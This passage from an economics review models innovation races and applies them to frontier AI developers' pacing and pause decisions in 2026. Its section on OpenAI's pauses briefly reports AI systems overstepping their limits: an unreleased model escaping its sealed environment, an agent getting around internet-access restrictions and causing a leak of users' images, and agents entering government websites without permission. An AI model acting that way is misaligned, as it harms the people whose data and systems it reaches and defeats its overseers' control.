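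Computers last for years, so even a monopolist in the processor market has reason to innovate. Intel has to persuade people who already own one of its chips to buy a better one. Competition adds pressure to stay ahead but also reduces the profit from each improvement, and the second effect can be larger. An earlier version of the study, Gordon and Goettler (2010), found that competition increases innovation if customers care enough about quality and little enough about price.

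These results compare a market with and without a particular rival, so they do not show whether Intel worked harder in the years when AMD was close behind.

### Competition and the gap between firms

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt tested the step-by-step model of innovation on British firms. They measured competition by how low an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, weighted by how often they were cited.

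Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, a pattern economists call an inverted U. In the model, many industries have evenly matched firms when competition is weak, and these firms innovate more as competition increases. When competition is strong, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged laggard, so further competition slows innovation.

The earlier step-by-step example with imitation also produces this pattern as tougher competition lowers the profit of level firms.

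| Yearly profit of each level firm | Share of time level | New advances per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no price competition) | 46% | 0.523 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 0.547 |
| 0 (toughest competition) | 29% | 0.542 |

The differences in the last column are small, so a real industry could easily show no visible peak.

Aghion and his co-authors found that the gap between leaders and laggards was wider in more competitive industries, as their model predicts. The inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation was also steeper in industries where firms were close together. Such tests have a weakness, because profit margins and innovation affect each other. The researchers addressed this by using policy changes, such as the European single market, that altered competition for reasons other than innovation.

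The relationship between competition and innovation may have a different shape in different industries. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, a later study of disk drives, covers 1996 to 2016, when mergers and exits reduced about a dozen manufacturers to three. It found that beyond a certain point more competition made little difference to innovation, which levelled off instead of peaking and then falling.

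Keum's *Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism* compared leaders and laggards among listed American companies between 1986 and 2006, using 79,555 yearly observations. It classed a firm as a laggard if its profitability was below its industry's median. Laggards had about 1.4 per cent fewer patents than leaders three years later.

The gap in patenting between laggards and leaders depended on how uncertain government policy was, which Keum measured by how often newspapers wrote about that uncertainty. By his estimates, laggards had about 5 per cent fewer patents than leaders after the calmest year and about 1 per cent more after the most uncertain one. This shift was larger in industries where research spending normally produced predictable results. This fits the theory that a laggard competes harder when luck can upset the leader's advantage. But a firm with low profits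 is not necessarily behind in research, and policy uncertainty is different from uncertainty about whether a discovery will work.

### The race to sequence the human genome

Doraszelski's example of a leader that responded aggressively is the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. After the company Celera Genomics entered the race in 1998, the project set an earlier target date, and it sped up dramatically during 1999.

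The race between Celera and the public project to complete a draft looks more like a tie, although Doraszelski writes that Celera won it in 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in the same week in February 2001. Celera also assembled its draft partly from data that the public project had been releasing as it went along. If the goal was a finished sequence, the public project won, because it completed one in April 2003, after Celera had turned to developing drugs.

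Celera's entry was probably only one reason for the faster pace. A faster sequencing machine came on the market at about the same time, and both sides used it. The public project's scientists also wanted the sequence to be free for everyone and feared that a company would restrict access. A leader that cared only about being first might have responded less strongly.

### How often laggards catch up

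The table sets out the main patterns and the models they fit best.

| Source | Industry | Who responded to whom | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | Disk drives | Laggards innovated more than the leader | Reinganum's race, or a stock of knowledge |
| Igami | Disk drives | Established firms moved later than entrants | Replacement effect |
| *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* | Disk drives | Leaders kept their position in mature generations | Increasing dominance |
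| Khanna, as cited by Doraszelski | High-end computers | Laggards tried to catch up | Action-reaction |
| Cockburn and Henderson | Drug discovery | No clear response to rivals' budgets | Several prizes, with knowledge spreading between firms |
| Thompson and Kuhn | Many industries | Losers did less follow-on research than winners | Stages, with a reward for second place |
| Goettler and Gordon | Computer processors | The leader would innovate slightly faster without its rival | Competition reduces the reward for innovation |
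| Aghion and co-authors, 2005 | British industry | Competition widened the gap between firms | Step-by-step innovation |
| Keum | Listed American companies | Laggards patented less, except in uncertain times | Discouragement, weaker when luck matters more |
| Human genome | Gene sequencing | The leader sped up when a laggard entered | Aggressive response by a leader |

Three of the ten cases show laggards or newcomers innovating more or sooner, and all three come from computer hardware. Four show laggards becoming discouraged or leaders keeping their lead, though the laggards in Thompson and Kuhn had already lost the race. The other three fit neither group. In the drug trials Krieger studied, both leaders and laggards were more likely to quit after a similar project failed.

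Field data probably overstate how often laggards catch up, because they usually include only the laggards still in the race. Suppose ten laggards each spend 100 a year. After falling behind, six quit and the other four raise their spending to 125. Data on those four alone would show laggards increasing their spending by 25 per cent, although the average for all ten has fallen by half. Some laggards also disappear from the data because a rival buys them and closes their project.

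The choice of industries also biases the evidence. Researchers study industries in which several firms keep launching products that are easy to compare, which leaves out industries where falling behind has driven everyone else out. If a small lead settled a race at once, as in ε-preemption, researchers would have only one firm to observe.

Differences in ability can cause errors in the opposite direction. If a firm leads because it is more able, its larger budget can look like an effect of its lead, and a laggard that would have spent less anyway will seem discouraged. Krieger's data avoid part of the selection problem because they record when firms end their projects. A better test of the effect of position would also need data on when each firm learned that it was ahead or behind, which outsiders can rarely observe.

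## Races in which progress can destroy everyone's prize

With some technologies, one firm's progress could ruin every firm, including those far behind. Most of the models so far leave out this danger, which gives the leader a reason to slow down and the laggard a reason to want the leader to be careful.

Economists have modelled such races mainly among developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's interest in safety, but in their model each developer makes one decision and never reacts to a rival's progress. Several 2026 working papers go further, though their results may still change.

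### How far rivals go before they stop

In July 2026 Drew Fudenberg, who had helped develop the ε-preemption model, and Andrew Koh published *Racing To Ruin*, a model of two firms that each advance their technology at a fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, with a hazard rate λ that depends on the leader's technology. If both stop before a disaster occurs, the risk ends and they continue to earn profits.

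Let α be the yearly rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. If the firm continues for a short time dt while its rival stands still, its future profits grow by a factor of 1 + α·dt, but it keeps them only with probability 1 − λ·dt. It should therefore continue while α is greater than λ and stop once

α ≤ λ

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which level firms meet this condition. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and gain nothing by continuing alone. That point is the upper bound on how far the technology advances. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

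Suppose progress raises the value of a firm's sales by 30 per cent a year and also wins it market share, which is worth another 50 per cent a year when firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 per cent a year. The table applies the formulas in *Racing To Ruin* to this case.

| Stopping point | Years of progress | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
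|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms jointly | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The firms would do best jointly to stop after a year, because one firm gains only the market share that the other loses. Good information limits the race in this example, but the firms still race for more than a year.

The firms may stop together at the upper bound, or one may choose to be the laggard by stopping earlier and letting the other go a little further. Stopping early can benefit a firm when a small lead wins much of the market, because the leader then has less to gain from continuing. In one of the paper's examples, firms that stayed level would both stop after about 4.3 years. If one stopped after 3.0 years, the other would stop after about 3.35, when its four-month lead would already have won it two-thirds of the market.

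### Slow news and distrust

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger.

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is 1 a year, so a continuing race ends in disaster after a year on average. Stopping at once would be best for both firms and worth 10 times their current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times for racing forever. But if news takes an average of more than 15 years to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium, because stopping first is worth less than racing. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, so they overshoot the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

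Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two years on average, the same example gives three outcomes:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even between two rational firms.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
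- Above 17 per cent, stopping first pays if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50 per cent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because racing is very dangerous in this example. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the paper's formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 38 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

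Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make disaster more likely. Rational firms that plan to stop on the same day are each tempted to wait for proof that the other has done so, and faster proof makes waiting more attractive. In the original example, if each firm thinks its rival is 8 per cent likely to be rational, rational firms can agree to stop at once when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

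### A leader that waits for safety

Firms can often pause and start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), each firm can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, the hazard rate depends on how far ahead of safety the leader is, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. Development costs nothing.

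One possible equilibrium, called the pacing equilibrium, has these rules:

- The laggard always races.
- The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or the laggard catches up. At the threshold, it moves at the same pace as safety.
- Level firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.

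Under ε-preemption the laggard quits, but here it keeps racing. Racing is free for the laggard and adds no danger, because only the leader's technology creates risk. It also gives the leader a reason to wait, since if the laggard slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer before the two could keep pace together.

Whether this equilibrium exists depends on the hazard. The example below uses numbers from the paper, with ten years as the unit of time. It keeps the hazard rate constant above the threshold. Racing raises a firm's profit by 20 per cent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10 per cent, the interest rate is 30 per cent, and safety moves at half the speed of a racing firm.

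| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, and no equilibrium in which level firms keep pace with safety forever | Racing together adds 5 points a year to profit growth, which outweighs the danger |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing | Both firms prefer to pace together, but a firm that slows alone gives up 10 points of growth |
| Above 10% | Pacing, and not racing | Slowing down pays even if the rival never does |

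If the hazard rises with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which would be 2 and 4 per cent if safety moved at 80 per cent of racing speed. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing.

### How much of a lead the leader gives up

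Suppose the hazard rate is 9 per cent, so both equilibria are possible. The leader is at the safety threshold, and its lead over the laggard is one year of racing. If the leader keeps pace with safety, the laggard catches up in two years.

| What the leader does | What the laggard does after catching up | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | Never catches up | 3.45 |
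| Keeps pace with safety | Keeps pace too | 3.70 |
| Keeps pace until caught, then races | Races | 3.40 |

The leader uses up its whole lead either way. Its gain depends on what the laggard does afterwards, and the leader can't secure the better outcome by slowing down alone.

A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait in this example. The laggard takes longer to catch up, so the benefit of pacing together comes later, and in the meantime the laggard's progress cuts into the leader's profit. By the paper's formulas, a leader up to about 2.9 years ahead would wait, and one further ahead would race forever. If the hazard rate were above 10 per cent, the leader would wait however large its lead.

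Starting above the threshold also makes waiting less attractive, because the firms remain in danger until safety catches up with them. Firms that are level with each other would keep racing if they were above the threshold by more than about seven months of racing. If the hazard is constant, a leader either waits immediately or never waits. Advancing a little further before waiting benefits the leader only if the hazard starts low and rises with distance, as in some of the paper's examples.

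### Hidden progress

AI developers usually have more capable systems in-house than on sale. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model as a fixed delay before a new system goes on sale, earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that has agreed to pace itself can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

Pacing fails below the lower limit whatever the delay, can survive any delay above the upper limit, and between the two can survive only if the delay is short enough. By the paper's formula, pacing in the example can survive a delay of up to about six years at a hazard rate of 9 per cent, two years at 7 per cent, and ten months at 6 per cent. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

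### More firms, less safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, safety either doesn't improve or improves by itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms race, a larger share of the industry's fixed resources goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a disaster.

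They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it instead causes a disaster that costs every firm 250. A lone firm would expect to lose 5 and would not build it. If a rival is certain to build it, a firm expects to lose 75 by staying out but only 40 by joining the race with an even chance of winning, so it races too.

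In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical market size it can also make AGI safer. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. The firms choose their resources only once, so the model can't show whether a leader would commit to caution more readily than a laggard.

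### One cautious laboratory or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of such a commitment. In the model, three AI laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so slower laboratories reach each level of capability better prepared. A disaster at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. In the contest for a commercial prize, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

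| Arrangement | Share of computing used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

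A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint value would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, the monthly interest rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly interest rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories this comes to about 8.3 per cent. Interest accounts for 0.25, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

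If only one laboratory adopts the common-rule share of 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as the one the common rule achieves. Under Gan's formulas, the rivals would finish in about 20 months and the cautious laboratory's chance of the prize would fall from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if one laboratory makes a small cut, its rivals speed up when the prize is small compared with everything else each laboratory stands to lose.

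Requiring more safety research also achieves less than it seems to. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Gan expects the same problem with the September 2026 White House accord, which covers audits but not speed. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

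These figures are calibrated scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, but the model does calculate how much a common rule would slow it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for an average of 44 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

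### Which assumption drives which result

The papers disagree about what a leader should do partly because they make different assumptions about pauses and risk.

| Assumption | Result that depends on it | What may change without it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that stops can't restart | The upper bound on how far rivals go | Threats to resume can support stopping earlier or racing further |
| Danger ends when firms stop | A higher hazard makes firms stop sooner | Firms stop only if the hazard is growing fast enough |
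| Development costs nothing | The laggard always races | A laggard may quit, as in ε-preemption |
| Only the leader's technology creates danger | The laggard can catch up without adding risk | A stop by one firm may make it safer for the other to race on |
| Laboratories keep a constant research share | One laboratory's restraint has a limited effect | Laboratories could slow down or speed up as the gap between them changes |

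The second row can reverse the effect of a high hazard. If the danger remains after firms stop, *Racing To Ruin* shows that the stopping condition becomes

α ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which further progress raises the hazard. A severe hazard that isn't growing would never stop the race, because stopping would not reduce it. In the example with the upper bound of 3.5 years, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, while α is 0.8 for level firms. They would never stop.

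Research costs matter because whenever the leader waits in the pacing equilibrium, it waits for a laggard that is sure to catch up. If research were expensive enough to make the laggard quit, the leader could keep pace with safety without losing its lead, provided the laggard did not come back when it saw the leader slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. The argument for the upper bound in *Racing To Ruin* extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop. Pacing may be harder with several laggards, since the leader would have to expect all of them to keep pace after catching up.

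Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that firms know the hazard rate. Real developers disagree about it, and one optimistic firm could end a joint pace. In the example with limits of 5 and 10 per cent, a firm that put the hazard rate at 4 per cent would expect to gain by racing, even if its rival put it at 9 per cent and was willing to keep to the joint pace.

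## Which results carry over to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The results in the earlier sections depend on assumptions about how a race works, and these companies' actions and disclosures up to December 2026 fit some of those assumptions much better than others.

### Laggards often take the lead

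Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since a model from Anthropic overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a score of 161 to 160, which ProPakistani reported as the company's first lead since 2024.

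These figures count against ε-preemption, in which the smallest head start makes every rival quit, and against any model in which nobody can pass the leader. They fit the stage-race models better, because in those models luck can let a laggard overtake the leader.

The rankings are weaker evidence about effort. The 17 changes are counted by model, so some may be a company replacing its own model. Others may only reflect product cycles, as in the field studies of other industries. The rankings do not show whether the leader or the laggard spends more, so they cannot settle the dispute between increasing dominance and action-reaction.

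The gap is steadier further back, where developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have neither caught up nor quit. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate.

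### Second place pays

In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. A week later, second-place OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had left it short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

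The assumption that a loser gets nothing does not describe the frontier AI market. Before June 2026, Anthropic had gone well over a year without leading Epoch AI's index. It was still valued at $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November, and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors may be paying for the chance of a much larger prize later, so the valuation does not show what second place earns today.

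The results on second-place payoffs therefore gain support. In the two-stage example, a payment to the loser made every firm work less hard and reduced what a leader lost by pausing. So far the payment seems to go mainly to firms that stay near the frontier, which would give laggards a reason to stay in the race. But if cheap, "good enough" models capture most of the market, a firm could collect the payment while far behind the frontier, as makers of generic drugs do. How much of the market these models will capture is very uncertain, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank.

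### Whether there is anything to win

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line. They are writing about the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, whereas countries keep building up military AI capabilities, which rivals soon copy. A country could win the military race for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. Few commercial AI products become more useful as more people use them, so customers can switch to a competitor.

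If Arbel and Tokson are right, there is less support for models with a single prize, including Gan's contest for commercial leadership and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race to build AGI. Models of endless races would describe the industry better, and a leader that slowed down would lose some months of higher profit rather than the whole prize.

The main argument on the other side is that AI may soon do most of the research on its successors, so that a small lead would compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns, and expect chips and electricity to limit progress before a leader could get out of its rivals' reach. There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times'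 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

When research speeds up, a leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. In Gan's model, capability rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 100 per cent at its end, and research speeds up during that period. The table shows what his formulas give for a leader and for a laggard that follows the same path four months later.

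| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 3% |
| 12 | 29% | 15% |
| 18 | 100% | 41% |

The laggard is less than halfway when the leader finishes, but only four months behind. The leader can therefore spend at most four months on safety, however large the gap in capability looks. Gan attributes three-quarters of the danger to the last three months of the leader's path, so a four-month lead would let the leader stretch that period to seven months and still finish at the same time as the laggard. Four extra months of safety research would cut the later hazard rate by about 29 per cent at each level of capability, though the leader's existing system would remain dangerous during the delay.

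The calculation assumes that the laggard gets the same help from its own AI as the leader did at the same stage. If a leader could use its better models to earn more and buy more chips than the laggard has at that stage, its lead in months would also grow, and the results on increasing returns to knowledge would apply.

### Ideas leak and chips do not

In Doraszelski's model, each firm has a private stock of knowledge, but AI developers have trouble keeping theirs private. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Competitors also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

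A release can help rivals even when the developer explains little about it. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that spending more computation on each answer worked, and competitors redirected their research. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. The same mechanism operates in Choi's race with a stage of unknown difficulty.

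Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead because their advantage rests on factories, capital and skills that nobody can write down. An AI developer's lead in computing power is closer to these cases than its lead in ideas is.

Because of leakage, the effect of a leader's pause also depends on what it pauses. If it stops releasing models, it stops giving rivals outputs to copy and proof of what works, so laggards that rely on copying should slow down too. If it stops training but keeps selling its current model, those laggards can keep learning from that model.

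### What rivals can see

The public rankings cover only models that companies have released, so a rival that relies on them alone may be wrong about who is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and withheld the model from the public. The OpenAI model that escaped the sealed environment in which the company was running it in the summer of 2026 was also unreleased.

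This weakens the case for applying results that require firms to see each other's progress immediately, including the upper bound in *Racing To Ruin* on how far rivals go. It strengthens the case for applying results on hidden progress, including Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy can break a joint slowdown.

Outside evaluators could reduce that secrecy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies have since given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research is an example of what such access can reveal to competitors.

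### Fear of a particular winner

Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American officials make the same argument about China, and Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese-controlled AI. In both cases the harm from losing depends on who wins, which economists call an identity-dependent externality. This supports applying the results on racing out of fear to frontier AI developers.

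The same models imply that a competitor can slow down if the rival it fears also slows down. Amodei's plan fits this, combining a slower pace in democratic countries with limits on chip exports to China and talks with China about safety.

Arbel and Tokson reply that the fear helps create the race, because each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. The firms in the worked example on mistaken fear sped each other up this way. The blogger thezvi accepts that the worry about China is real but thinks the American lead is large enough to make it manageable.

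Companies also fear careless rivals at home, but any company can use that argument, and each has a reason to stay in front if it believes it is the safest. Amodei instead hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt good safety practices because they attract staff and customers. In the laboratory race with safe and unsafe moves, players copied each other's unsafe moves, while Amodei is betting that companies will copy safe practices. According to thezvi, Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws others into racing to build superintelligence.

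### A policy tied to the size of the lead

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training if its models reached a dangerous threshold and it could not be certain they were safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive's explanation, as Semafor reported, was that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with three conditional ones:

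- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can.
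- If a competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

The first promise is close to the two-stage race's advice that a leader should go slowly only while it is ahead. The second resembles the joint pace in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. But neither condition is likely to hold often. With a median stay of seven weeks at the top, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close, and one careless competitor would be enough to cancel the second promise.

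When neither condition holds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not require a delay. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification. The July version commits the company to "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic defends the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, by contrast, one laboratory's restraint still makes a catastrophe less likely. However, Gan holds safety effort fixed, so his model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, the loss of safety research.

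According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive measures or a pause. The new policy still leaves a similar temptation, because a company that would prefer not to wait can conclude that its lead is not significant.

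OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a promise from a laggard would let the leader slow down without fear of OpenAI catching up. But it would be hard to keep for a firm that expects to retake the lead within weeks, and OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a different idea with his staff, a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories.

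### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after the sandbox escape. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report from 1 December, that pause followed several breaches. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In another, agents entered government websites without permission. It was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

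OpenAI paused both times mainly to fix security problems. Its controls had failed, and a company with no lead would have had the same reason to stop. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause seriously hurt the company's ability to compete, so OpenAI may also have given up some of its position. But it was short of computing power that month, and a firm that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by training fewer models.

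### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

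This is the clearest case of a company choosing to use up its lead. Anthropic had ranked first in September, nothing forced it to stop, and Amodei described the delays as costly. Six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. If a model's chance of losing first place were the same every week, a median stay of seven weeks in first place would mean a 45 per cent chance of losing it within six weeks.

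Outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead Anthropic gave up by pausing, because its position depends on internal models that rivals have not seen, and a rival that also paused would gain less. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead on many earlier occasions, but thezvi considers the record mixed and thinks the company sometimes had little choice.

Anthropic's other step addresses the shared hazard more directly. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, so that AI cannot speed up its own development without a check. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a company built a new model every three months and used each to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 15 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 66 to 99 per cent. The shared-hazard models predict that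 a firm acting alone will choose a shorter wait than it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic's restraint also depends on how large it thinks the risks are. Amodei believes careful developers can make them very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### Calls for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to limit the speed of AI development, following up an essay from September. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had all supported the first essay's call, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools for a slower pace. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

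The chief executives' support is weak evidence of what they will do, because even a firm that planned to race would want its rival to agree to slow down.

An agreement would also need a measure of progress that rivals could check. Altman and Brockman proposed changing limits on how far AI may surpass people, along with common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. They suggested basing the standards on how well a model predicts text, but did not propose any means of enforcement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that text prediction performance is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

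On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only joint agreement of that year. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it does not cover the speed of development and has no penalties. Gan accepts that the audits may reduce the shared hazard by making companies take more care, but he does not expect them or other safety requirements to slow the race.
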